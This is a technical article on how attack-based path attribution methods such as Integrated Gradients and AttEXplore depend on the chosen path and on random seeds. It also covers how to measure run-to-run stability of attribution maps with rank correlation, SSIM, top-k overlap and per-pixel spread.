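Random draws send an attack along different paths, which can divide the credit differently among the pixels. If two paths start at the same image and end at the same adversarial example, the model's output changes by the same amount along both, so the total credit is the same even if the maps differ. Similarly, two hikers who climb from the same car park to the same summit gain the same height, but one may gain most of it while walking north and the other while walking east.

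### One function, several maps

Let a path $\gamma(t)$ run from $a$ at $t=0$ to $b$ at $t=1$. Feature $i$ receives the credit

$$A_i(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

By the chain rule, the sum of these integrands over all features is the rate at which $f$ changes along the path. Its integral is $f(b)-f(a)$ for any path from $a$ to $b$. Lundstrom and colleagues derive completeness from the fundamental theorem for line integrals, and the result covers bent paths and paths on which a feature reverses direction. Completeness fixes only the sum of the credits, so each feature's credit can still depend on the path.

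The function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ is a simple example of the difference. Along a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. The slope for $x_1$ is the current value of $x_2$, and the slope for $x_2$ is the current value of $x_1$.

On the straight path both features equal $t$, so each receives an attribution of $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 1/2$. If $x_1$ moves first, $x_2$ is still 0 during that move, so the slope for $x_1$ is zero and $x_1$ receives an attribution of 0. Then $x_2$ moves while $x_1$ is 1 and receives the entire increase in the output. Moving $x_2$ first swaps the two attributions.

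| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ up to 2, then $x_1$ up to 1, then $x_2$ back to 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Every split between 0 and 1 is also possible. On the curve $x_2 = x_1^k$, for example, $x_1$ receives $1/(k+1)$ and $x_2$ receives the rest.

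The last row is outside that range. Its path gives $x_2$ negative credit, although raising $x_2$ never lowers the output as long as $x_1$ isn't negative. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that this can happen only on paths where some feature reverses direction. Attack paths often do this, but much of the theory behind path methods excludes such paths because it comes from work on cost sharing, where a negative share would make no sense.

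### How far apart the shares can be

For two features, Green's theorem gives the exact difference between the maps from two paths. The theorem converts an integral around a closed loop into an integral over the area inside the loop. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two paths with the same endpoints, with $P$ on the lower right and $Q$ on the upper left, like the "$x_1$ first" and "$x_2$ first" paths above. Going along $P$ and back along $Q$ makes a counterclockwise loop around the region $R$ between them. For any functions $L$ and $M$, the theorem states

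$$\oint L\,dx_1 + M\,dx_2 = \iint_R\left(\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_1}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_2}\right)dx_1\,dx_2$$

The credit for $x_1$ is the integral of $\partial f/\partial x_1$ with respect to $x_1$. Setting $L=\partial f/\partial x_1$ and $M=0$ therefore gives

$$A_1(P)-A_1(Q) = -\iint_R \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2$$

Setting $L=0$ and $M=\partial f/\partial x_2$ gives the same quantity with a plus sign for $x_2$, so any credit one feature loses goes to the other. The mixed second derivative inside the integral is the rate at which the slope for one feature changes as the other feature changes. For $x_1x_2$ it equals 1 everywhere, and the region between the two right-angled paths has area 1, so the credit for $x_1$ differs by 1 between them. The straight line cuts this region in half, so its credits differ from those of either right-angled path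 by 1/2.

If the paths cross, the same calculation applies to each enclosed region, with the sign reversed wherever $P$ runs above $Q$. With more than two features, the difference in one feature's credit is a sum of these area terms, one for each of the other features.

The path therefore makes no difference when every mixed second derivative is zero, as in an additive model, $f(x)=h_1(x_1)+h_2(x_2)+\dots$. Feature $i$ then receives $h_i(b_i)-h_i(a_i)$ on every path. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) makes a similar point about linear models, for which attribution has a standard definition, and also distinguishes interaction from correlation. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but they interact only if the network's response to one depends on the value of the other.

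Attributions for an additive model can still depend on the path if the model's last step is nonlinear. Suppose a classifier adds two features and turns the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function, $f=\sigma(x_1+x_2)$, and both features rise from 0 to 4. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9997. If $x_1$ changes first, it receives 0.482 and $x_2$ only 0.018, because the probability has already levelled off by the time $x_2$ changes. Attributing the sum $x_1+x_2$ instead would give each feature 4 on any path. Whether the path matters can therefore depend on whether a method attributes the probability, as AGI does, or the score that enters the sigmoid.

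The score of a ReLU network is linear within each patch, so its second derivatives there are zero, and inputs interact only at the borders between patches, where the gradient jumps. The function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ has one such border, the line $x_1=x_2$. Only $x_2$ affects the output below this line, and only $x_1$ affects it above. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The straight path and the path that moves $x_2$ first both stay above the border, so both give $x_1$ the full credit of 1. The path that moves $x_1$ first goes below the border, and $x_2$ gets all the credit. Nearby paths can therefore give different maps if a border separates them, even though paths much farther apart can agree when they stay on the same side.

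The small size of adversarial changes should limit how much the path matters, but this argument is weakest for the deep networks that people most want to explain. If each of two features moves steadily by at most $\epsilon$, the area between two paths is at most $\epsilon^2$, while the credits shrink only in proportion to $\epsilon$. For a smooth function and a small enough $\epsilon$, the path should therefore hardly matter. In an image, however, each pixel value can interact with about 150,000 others, and the gradients of deep networks are far from smooth. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reviews evidence that the gradient of a deep network locally resembles white noise, and that the number of jumps in it can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case. When VGG-16, an image classifier, processed successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient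 of its "barbell" score changed much faster than the score.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) also give direct evidence that the path matters for an image network when both endpoints stay fixed. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, they compare two paths from the same black baseline to the same photograph of a house finch. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path, brightening all the pixels together. At each step, Guided Integrated Gradients moves only the pixels with the smallest absolute gradients (the lowest 10% in the paper) towards their final values. Both methods put credit on the bird, but the straight path leaves far more scattered credit elsewhere. The path from a black image to a photograph is much longer than a typical attack path, so this comparison can't show how large the effect is for small attacks.

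### Why the sum is a poor check

Comparing the sum of the credits with the change in the output shows whether a program takes enough steps, but not whether the map depends on the path. In all four maps in the table for $x_1x_2$, the credits sum exactly to the change in the output.

A formula from *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) makes it clear how little the check tests. At each step $k$, the output changes by some amount $\delta f^{(k)}$, and the method shares this amount among the $N$ features with weights that add up to 1:

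$$\phi_i \approx \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^N w_i^{(k)} = 1$$

Weights proportional to the gradient give approximately Integrated Gradients, while weights proportional to the squared gradient give Important Direction Gradient Integration, another published method. The credits add up to the full change for any weights, even if every pixel gets the weight $1/N$ and the gradient isn't used.

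Insertion and deletion scores are a more demanding test, but they can also fail to reveal a change of path. Zhu and colleagues report almost identical average insertion scores on Inception-v3, 0.2274 for Integrated Gradients and 0.2266 for Guided Integrated Gradients, even though the guided path is used because it produces visibly different maps. Guided Integrated Gradients scores somewhat better on deletion, with 0.0225 against 0.0265.

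### Attacks that end in different places

So far both paths have ended at the same point, but in practice the random draws usually change the adversarial example as well as the path to it.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied where PGD ends up on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each of five test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the $\epsilon$-ball and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were tightly concentrated, with no outliers, both for normally trained networks and for networks trained to resist attacks. The resistant networks had much lower losses.

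The endpoints themselves were spread out. Mądry and colleagues measured the distance and angle between every pair of maxima. The distances were close to those expected between two random points in the ball, and the angles were close to 90°, which is typical of unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions. If $d$ is the number of pixel values, two random points in the ball are about $\epsilon\sqrt{2d/3}$ apart, so a typical pixel value differs by about $0.8\epsilon$ between them. This is a large difference, because the attack can move a pixel value by at most $\epsilon$ from the original.

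These endpoints are also separate peaks of the loss. Along the straight line between two of them, the loss was highest at the ends and lowest in the middle, though it stayed well above the loss at a random point in the ball. Some of the changes had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so to a first approximation they should have lowered the loss.

If an attribution map divides the loss among pixel changes, the maps from two runs will have nearly the same total, because the runs reach similar losses. The maps may still divide that total among quite different pixel changes, because the runs can end at adversarial examples that are far apart. Comparing the totals therefore gives almost no evidence of whether the runs ended at the same adversarial example.

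Later papers measured how restarts affect the success of attacks rather than the distance between endpoints. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) recommends random restarts because they let an attack explore more of the input space, especially against networks trained for robustness. *ME-Net* (2019) counts an image as safe only if none of the restarts fools the classifier. Under a 100-step attack with a step size of 4/255, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 network was 43.8%, 43.3% and 41.9% for three numbers of restarts. The largest gap, 1.9 percentage points, is small, which fits the concentrated losses. But for the images in that gap, the attack's success depended on the starting point. On such an image, an attack-based method would produce a map that explains a change of label in one run and a map for a failed attack in another.

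The measurements by Mądry and colleagues don't apply directly to every attack-based method. They used small images, starting points spread over the whole ball, and runs that continued until the loss levelled off. AttEXplore always starts at the original image and takes ten steps, so its endpoints may lie closer together. AGI is designed to reach a different endpoint for each false class. In *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024), the endpoint depends on a reference image sampled from another class. The method repeatedly changes the original image to make the network's internal representation of it more like that of the reference, and uses the last image as the baseline. A different reference therefore changes both the path and its endpoint.

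Distant endpoints can also give the same map. Suppose an attack tries to maximize $f=x_1^2+x_2^2$, starting at (0, 0) and changing each feature by up to 1. All four corners of the square are maxima with an output of 2. The map is (1, 1) for every corner because the function is additive and treats positive and negative changes alike.

With $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$, the endpoint can completely change the map. A random start puts one feature slightly ahead of the other. Only the leading feature has a non-zero gradient, so the attack raises it to 1 and leaves the other at its starting value. If the program counts the jump from the original image to the starting point, the map is exactly (1, 0) when $x_1$ starts ahead and (0, 1) when $x_2$ does. The output reaches 1 in both cases. Networks may well have some images where the endpoint strongly affects the map and others where it has little effect. A user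 can't tell which kind an image is from the distances between endpoints, and has to compare the maps.

### Small gradients and full-sized steps

Most of these attacks use only the sign of each gradient, which can turn a small random difference into a large one. Suppose the loss has a gradient of 0.1 for some pixel, and the attack measures it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. The measured gradient is negative whenever the noise falls below −0.1, half a standard deviation below its mean, which happens 31% of the time. The attack then moves the pixel a full step $s$ in the wrong direction, and the pixel ends up $2s$ from where it would otherwise have been.

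Averaging 20 independent draws reduces the standard deviation to $0.2/\sqrt{20}\approx 0.045$ and the chance of a wrong sign to about 1%. The benefit depends heavily on the size of the gradient:

| True gradient | Wrong sign with one draw | Wrong sign with the average of 20 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% | almost never |
| 0.1 | 31% | 1% |
| 0.03 | 44% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 48% | 41% |

If all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image had a gradient of 0.1, about 1% of them, or roughly 1,900, would still move the wrong way at each step. Pixels with gradients near zero move in an almost random direction, no matter how carefully the attack estimates the other gradients. Rounding differences between two graphics cards can also flip the sign of a gradient close enough to zero, so even a deterministic attack may take slightly different paths on different machines.

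Using the sign of the gradient lets every pixel change by the full amount allowed. Sign flips affect pixels with small gradients, which receive little credit for that step in either direction. But a flip also moves the image, and the attack computes every later gradient from the new position, which can change the credit for later steps.

A small example shows the consequences. Let the loss be

$$L(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.1x_2+8x_1x_2-6x_2^2$$

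with gradients $1+8x_2$ for $x_1$ and $0.1+8x_1-12x_2$ for $x_2$. The attack starts at (0, 0) and takes two steps of size 0.1. At the start the gradient is (1, 0.1), so noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never changes the sign for $x_1$ but flips the sign for $x_2$ in 31% of runs. Suppose that no other flip occurs and that the program computes the credit from the exact gradient at the beginning of each step.

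| | No flip | $x_2$ flips in step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in step 1 | (+0.1, +0.1) | (+0.1, −0.1) |
| Credit from step 1 | (0.10, 0.01) | (0.10, −0.01) |
| Gradient after step 1 | (1.8, −0.3) | (0.2, 2.1) |
| Change in step 2 | (+0.1, −0.1) | (+0.1, +0.1) |
| Credit from step 2 | (0.18, 0.03) | (0.02, 0.21) |
| Endpoint | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Final map | (0.28, 0.04) | (0.12, 0.20) |

One flip changes the most important feature from $x_1$ to $x_2$. In step 1, the flip changes the credit for $x_2$ by only 0.02 and doesn't affect the credit for $x_1$. Nearly all of the difference between the maps comes from step 2, where the two runs compute gradients at different points. Both runs end at the same input, and both maps add up to 0.32.

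The Green's theorem formula explains the difference. The two paths enclose a diamond with an area of 0.02, and the mixed second derivative is 8 everywhere, so the formula gives 8 × 0.02 = 0.16, exactly the credit that moved from one feature to the other. The change of ranking, however, is partly due to the coarse steps. The loss actually rises by only 0.2 along either path, and exact integration gives the maps (0.28, −0.08) and (0.12, 0.08). Feature $x_1$ then ranks first in both runs, but its credit still falls by more than half, and the credit for $x_2$ changes from negative to positive. In this example, comparing the sum of the credits with the change in the loss would have revealed the error from the coarse steps, but not the change of sign.

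An attack that moved each feature in proportion to its gradient would be much less sensitive to noise. With a step of 0.1 times the gradient, a measured gradient of 0.1 moves $x_2$ to 0.01, and a measured gradient of −0.05 moves it to −0.005. The next gradient for $x_1$ is then 1.08 or 0.96, compared with 1.8 or 0.2 for the signed attack. Noise still changes the path, but a feature with almost no slope no longer moves as far as one with a steep slope.

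### When different paths answer different questions

Sarpong and Commey take the view that none of these maps is wrong. They describe two paths that assign different credits as two ways of attributing the same total, which is "not necessarily an error", because attribution has no unique solution without further assumptions. In the product example, (0, 1) is the right map for someone who wants to know what $x_2$ adds once $x_1$ is in place. Sarpong and Commey also get (0, 1) from a straight line that starts at the baseline (1, 0), where $x_1$ is in place from the beginning.

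The reply can't be dismissed by proving mathematically that one path is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to features with equal roles and equal values, but they concede that averages over several paths can do so too. Their example, an older method from the cost-sharing literature, moves the features one at a time and averages over every possible order. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with the input (1, 3), this average gives each feature 1/2, while the straight line gives everything to $x_1$. They call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective". *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) likewise notes that a weighted average of path methods can treat equal features equally without being Integrated Gradients.

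Strengthening the symmetry requirement doesn't single out the straight line either. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) extends the requirement to features with different values, so that swapping two features in both the input and the baseline must also swap their credits. It then constructs a method that meets this stronger requirement without always following the straight line. The method moves one feature at a time between (1, 0) and (2, 1), does the same with the features swapped between (0, 1) and (1, 2), and follows the straight line everywhere else.

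The reply is most convincing when someone chooses a path for a stated purpose. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this for gene expression. A transcription factor is a protein that regulates other genes. If a model's prediction depends directly on a regulated gene, ordinary Integrated Gradients ranks that gene above the factor that controls it. The new method builds known causal links into the path, so that a change in the factor carries through to the genes it regulates, and it reports the factor's direct and indirect effects separately. A factor that the model doesn't use at all can then receive credit for its influence on a gene that the model does use. That credit would be a mistake in a map of what the model uses, but it is the intended result in a search for biological causes. The paper specifies the causal graph and the reason for using it, so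 readers can judge whether the credit is appropriate.

Guided Integrated Gradients and IG2 also use paths designed for a specific purpose. Kapishnikov and colleagues designed the Guided Integrated Gradients path to avoid regions where large gradients on irrelevant pixels build up as noise. Zhuo and Ge designed the IG2 path to follow the features that distinguish the image from the reference. Readers may disagree with these reasons, but they can see which path was chosen and why.

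A path that depends on a random draw has no such justification. Suppose a program randomly chooses whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ moves first in the product example, then prints only the map. A result of (0, 1) might be useful as a measure of what $x_2$ adds once $x_1$ is in place, but the user didn't ask for that and doesn't know the program computed it. The next run may give (1, 0), which measures what $x_1$ adds once $x_2$ is in place, under the same method name and settings.

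A weaker form of the reply can still hold, because people can choose a distribution of paths as deliberately as a single path. Lundstrom and colleagues define an ensemble of path methods as an average over paths with specified probabilities, so each ensemble produces one definite map. In the product example, choosing the path with a fair coin gives the map (1/2, 1/2). Similarly, AttEXplore's designers could argue that they want to explain a range of slightly different decision boundaries, which the noise represents. That is a legitimate goal, but the explanation would then be the expected map over all the noise, which a single run only estimates.

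## Measuring how much a map changes from run to run

The heatmap from a single run doesn't show how close it is to the expected map. To find out, the user has to rerun the method with other seeds and compare the results, which takes little programming. The answer depends heavily on the similarity measure, and even more on whether the user compares the maps themselves or only their average insertion and deletion scores.

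### The procedure

1. Fix everything except the seed: the trained weights, the preprocessed image, the class to explain and all the settings of the attack. Switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would add randomness of its own.
2. Run the program twice with the same seed. If the two maps differ, the cause is rounding in the hardware or a random draw that the seed doesn't control. Differences between seeds mean little unless they are clearly larger than this one.
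3. Run the program with $R$ different seeds and save the raw arrays. Saved heatmaps won't do, since plotting software often rescales the colours of each picture separately.
4. Put the maps into the same form. For a colour image, this usually means adding up the three channels of each pixel.
5. Compare every pair of maps, which makes $R(R-1)/2$ comparisons, and average the results for that image.
6. Repeat this for many images and report the spread of the averages, for example the median and the worst tenth.

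The choices in step 4 can hide real differences. Taking absolute values makes credits of 0.3 and −0.3 identical, so a change of sign disappears. Dividing each map by its total absolute credit makes sense if only the shares matter, but it hides a run in which the attack barely changed the output. Counting the runs in which the attack failed to change the label is also useful.

The number of seeds needed depends on whether the aim is to study one image or a method's typical behaviour. Three runs are too few for one important image. If a pixel's credit is normally distributed across runs, the 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times that value with three runs, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. For a method's typical behaviour, two runs on each of 100 images are more informative than 200 runs on one image, because some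 images may have much more stable maps than others.

### Four measures and what they leave out

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the pixels. The program ranks the $n$ pixels of each map by attribution and takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of pixel $i$. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation between two maps is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for opposite rankings. Every pixel counts equally, so in a photograph with a small object, the thousands of background pixels largely determine the result. The size of a pixel's credit matters only through its rank.

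The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares two maps $a$ and $b$ within a small window that slides across the image, and then averages over all window positions:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two maps. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. SSIM is 1 for identical maps, and unlike a rank correlation it reflects both where the credit lies and how large it is. But a window where both maps are blank also scores 1, so maps with large empty backgrounds look stable. SSIM also depends on the window size and on how the user scaled the maps.

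Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels that two maps share. It is the easiest of the four to explain and fits the way people read heatmaps, since they mostly look at the bright areas. It doesn't depend on the order within the top $k$ or on anything outside it. If one map's brightest pixels all lie one pixel to the left of the other's, the overlap can be zero even though the heatmaps look the same.

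The per-pixel standard deviation uses all the runs at once. For pixel $i$, with credit $A_i^{(r)}$ in run $r$ and average credit $\bar A_i$,

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(A_i^{(r)}-\bar A_i\big)^2}$$

An image of these values shows where a map is unstable, which a single similarity score can't. It doesn't show whether pixels vary together. The values are also in the map's own units, so comparing two methods requires a common scale.

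These numbers are hard to interpret without a reference level. For top-$k$ overlap, that level is $k/n$, the average fraction of their top $k$ that two random rankings of $n$ pixels share. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports overlaps for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features and notes that the values vary with this threshold. The paper also suggests that chance agreement is more likely for small colour photographs, where the top 10% contains about 307 values, than for tables with few columns. Some agreement is almost certain with 307 values, but the expected overlap is 10% in both cases. With 20 features, the top 10% contains only two, so the overlap can only be 0, ½ or 1.

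Correlations need a reference level even more, because two maps of the same photograph can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the network's decision. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases, runs the test with randomised weights on 40 images, starting at the output. With a random classifier layer, SmoothGrad maps still had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the originals, and with the last feature block randomised as well, it was 0.81. The paper attributes this to low-level image structure. A correlation of 0.8 between maps from two seeds would therefore be poor evidence of stability for SmoothGrad on that network. For Grad-CAM, a coarser method, the correlation fell to 0.39 with only the classifier layer randomised, so 0.8 would be much stronger evidence there.

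### Three maps of six pixels

Suppose an invented picture of a dog has six pixels. Pixels 1 and 2 cover the left ear, 3 and 4 the right ear, and 5 and 6 the background. Three seeds produce these maps:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Seed 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
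| Seed 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For seeds 1 and 3, the ranks differ by 3, 1, 2, 2, 0 and 0. The squares sum to 18, so $\rho = 1 - 108/210 = 0.49$. For SSIM, we can treat the whole picture as one window and set the constants to zero. All three maps contain the same six values, so their means and variances are equal, and SSIM reduces to the ordinary correlation between the credits.

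| Pair | Spearman | SSIM | Top-2 overlap | Top-4 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds 1 and 2 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Seeds 1 and 3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0 | 1 |
| Seeds 2 and 3 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 1 |

Depending on the measure, the same three maps are perfectly stable or no more stable than chance. The mean top-2 overlap is 0.33, which is what random rankings of the six pixels would give on average (2/6). The top-4 overlap is 1 for every pair because all three maps rank the four ear pixels above the background. Largely for the same reason, the Spearman correlation between seeds 1 and 3 is well above zero, even though the two maps rank different ears highest.

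The means also don't show that the maps for seeds 1 and 2 both put more weight on the left ear, with pixels swapped only within each ear, while the map for seed 3 puts more weight on the right ear. A low mean can come from one odd run or from disagreement among all of them, so the lowest pairwise value belongs in the report next to the mean.

The standard deviations of individual pixels show that all four ear pixels are unstable, but not that the two pixels in each ear rise and fall together. Adding up the credit for each ear before comparing runs shows this. The left ear gets 0.70, 0.70 and 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.26, which is larger than that of either pixel alone. Summing also removes the harmless swaps between seeds 1 and 2. If people will use the map to draw conclusions about whole ears, runs should be compared ear by ear. In a real image, averaging the map over small blocks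 before comparing serves the same purpose.

### Changing the seed in LIME and Meaningful Perturbation

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) made an early systematic study of how attribution maps change with a method's settings, including the seed. They drew 1,735 ImageNet images at random from those that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly. Two classifiers were the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two, GoogLeNet-R and ResNet-R, had the same designs but were trained adversarially, which makes a network less sensitive to small pixel changes.

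They varied the seed for two methods. LIME divides an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and greys out random sets of them. It scores each superpixel by the model's output when that superpixel stays visible. The study used 50 superpixels, which gives $2^{50}$ possible sets, about a quadrillion. LIME tries only a small sample of these, and the seed determines which ones.

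Meaningful Perturbation (MP) learns a mask that blurs as little of the image as possible while bringing the class score close to zero. This mask is the attribution map. MP's inventors started the optimization from a circular mask. Bansal and colleagues considered this strongly biased toward ImageNet, where most photographs have an object in the middle, so they started from random masks, as other users of MP do in practice.

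Neither LIME nor MP is attack-based. LIME doesn't follow gradients. MP follows them to lower the class score step by step, as an attack would, but it keeps its learned mask coarse to avoid producing adversarial examples, and it doesn't sum the gradients along the way.

For each image, Bansal and colleagues compared the map from seed 0 with those from seeds 1 to 4, which covers four of the ten possible pairs. If seed 0 gives an odd map for some image, that image looks less stable than it is, but over 1,735 images this should hardly affect the average. The table gives the average SSIM, followed by three measures of accuracy. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across seeds for one image, averaged over the images.

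| Method and classifier | SSIM between seeds | Insertion | Deletion | Localization error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, GoogLeNet | 0.5862 | 0.5844 ± 0.0458 | 0.1352 ± 0.0227 | 0.3260 ± 0.1458 |
| LIME, ResNet-50 | 0.5552 | 0.7224 ± 0.0421 | 0.1800 ± 0.0281 | 0.2951 ± 0.1565 |
| LIME, GoogLeNet-R | 0.7125 | 0.3832 ± 0.0432 | 0.1340 ± 0.0220 | 0.3331 ± 0.1030 |
| LIME, ResNet-R | 0.6722 | 0.4549 ± 0.0424 | 0.1437 ± 0.0223 | 0.3301 ± 0.1361 |
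| MP, GoogLeNet | 0.7412 | 0.5345 ± 0.0402 | 0.1275 ± 0.0278 | 0.2386 ± 0.1458 |
| MP, ResNet-50 | 0.7221 | 0.6184 ± 0.0556 | 0.2064 ± 0.0524 | 0.2651 ± 0.1892 |
| MP, GoogLeNet-R | 0.9572 | 0.4001 ± 0.0176 | 0.1222 ± 0.0086 | 0.2875 ± 0.0725 |
| MP, ResNet-R | 0.9476 | 0.4328 ± 0.0226 | 0.1407 ± 0.0121 | 0.2928 ± 0.0941 |

On the standard classifiers, changing only the seed reduced the SSIM between LIME maps to 0.55–0.59 and between MP maps to 0.72–0.74. SSIM has no natural threshold for "stable", but these values are well below 1, even though the seed carries no information about the model. The MP maps were much more stable on the adversarially trained networks.

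LIME also shows how a similarity measure can mislead. Bansal and colleagues used a third measure, which compares the directions of edges in the heatmaps, and LIME scored high on it. They explain that LIME divides the image into the same superpixels in every run, so the edges stay in the same places even when the credit assigned to each superpixel changes.

A method's accuracy scores don't show how similar its maps are from seed to seed. LIME on ResNet-50 has the highest insertion score in the table but the least similar maps. MP's maps on ResNet-50 are more alike than LIME's, yet their insertion scores vary more across seeds. Localization error, which measures how badly a map locates the main object, varies the most. For LIME on ResNet-50, the standard deviation across seeds is about half the mean for localization error and 6% of the mean for insertion.

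These standard deviations are for single images. Most papers publish only the average over a set of images, which barely changed from seed to seed. Bansal and colleagues computed the average score once for each seed and took the standard deviation of those averages, then did the same for other settings. Changing LIME's number of superpixels moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing its seed. For MP, changing the blur radius moved it 16.6 times as much as changing the seed, and changing the number of optimization steps moved it 74 times as much.

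LIME's average score is 130 times more sensitive to the number of superpixels than to the seed. This ratio is useful for judging which setting matters for a published average, but it is little help for a single explanation, because averaging removes most of the seed's effect. A new seed raises the score for some images and lowers it for others, and these changes mostly cancel. If they are independent, the standard deviation of an average over $n$ images is about $1/\sqrt n$ of the standard deviation for one image. For LIME on ResNet-50, this is $0.0421/\sqrt{1735}$, or about 0.001. Changing the number of superpixels probably shifts the scores of many images in the same direction, and such a shift doesn't cancel.

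### Three seeds in AttEXplore+

Zhu and colleagues ran AttEXplore+, an attack-based attribution method, on 1,000 ImageNet images and five models. They used different attacks under three random seeds, keeping the attack settings fixed, and computed the average insertion and deletion scores for each attack, model and seed. They describe the variation as "very small" for almost all the methods and conclude that the framework is "robust to randomness".

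Averaging over 1,000 images makes a small variation likely whether or not the individual maps are stable. Suppose that changing the seed altered each image's insertion score as much as it did for LIME, with a standard deviation of 0.045. The average would then have a standard deviation of $0.045/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.0014, which is too small to notice on a chart with insertion scores between 0.2 and 0.6. Even if the standard deviation for single images were 0.1, that of the average would be only about 0.003.

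Besides the problem with averaging over images, the scores for a single image can stay the same when its map changes. This happened in the coin-toss example, and it can happen with the dog maps too. Suppose the model gives "dog" a score of 0.9 if at least one ear is complete, 0.3 if only parts of ears are visible, and 0 if no part of either ear is visible. The pixels are inserted in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 with seed 1 and in the order 3, 4, 2, 1, 5, 6 with seed 3.

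| Pixels added or removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, seed 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Insertion, seed 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Deletion, seed 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion, seed 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both maps score 0.725 on insertion and 0.425 on deletion, although their two highest-ranked pixels do not overlap. A reader who saw only the first map would conclude that the model recognises the dog by its left ear, while the second map would suggest the right ear. Both maps do well on these scores, which measure whether the top pixels are sufficient for the prediction, not whether other pixels would also be sufficient. Photographs often contain such alternatives, since many objects have two eyes, four wheels or a large area of the same texture.

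Real attack-based maps can also have similar scores but give the highest attribution to different pixels. On Inception-v3, Yavari and colleagues measured an average insertion score of 0.5314 for FAMPE with a fixed frequency balance and 0.5316 for AttEXplore. Yet the map's highest-scoring pixel fell inside a human-drawn box around the object for 872 of the 1,000 images with FAMPE and 894 with AttEXplore, a difference of 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.9). This comparison is between two methods, not two seeds of one method, but an average insertion score that can't separate the methods is unlikely to detect a similar difference between seeds.

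Other tests that alter the image can be equally insensitive. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) shows that attribution methods highlight very different pixels in the same image. It then applies an older test, which crops the image to the smallest rectangle containing the top pixels and checks whether the prediction stays the same. On every classifier except a vision transformer, the test often gave nearly the same results for different methods and couldn't clearly separate them from a random choice of pixels.

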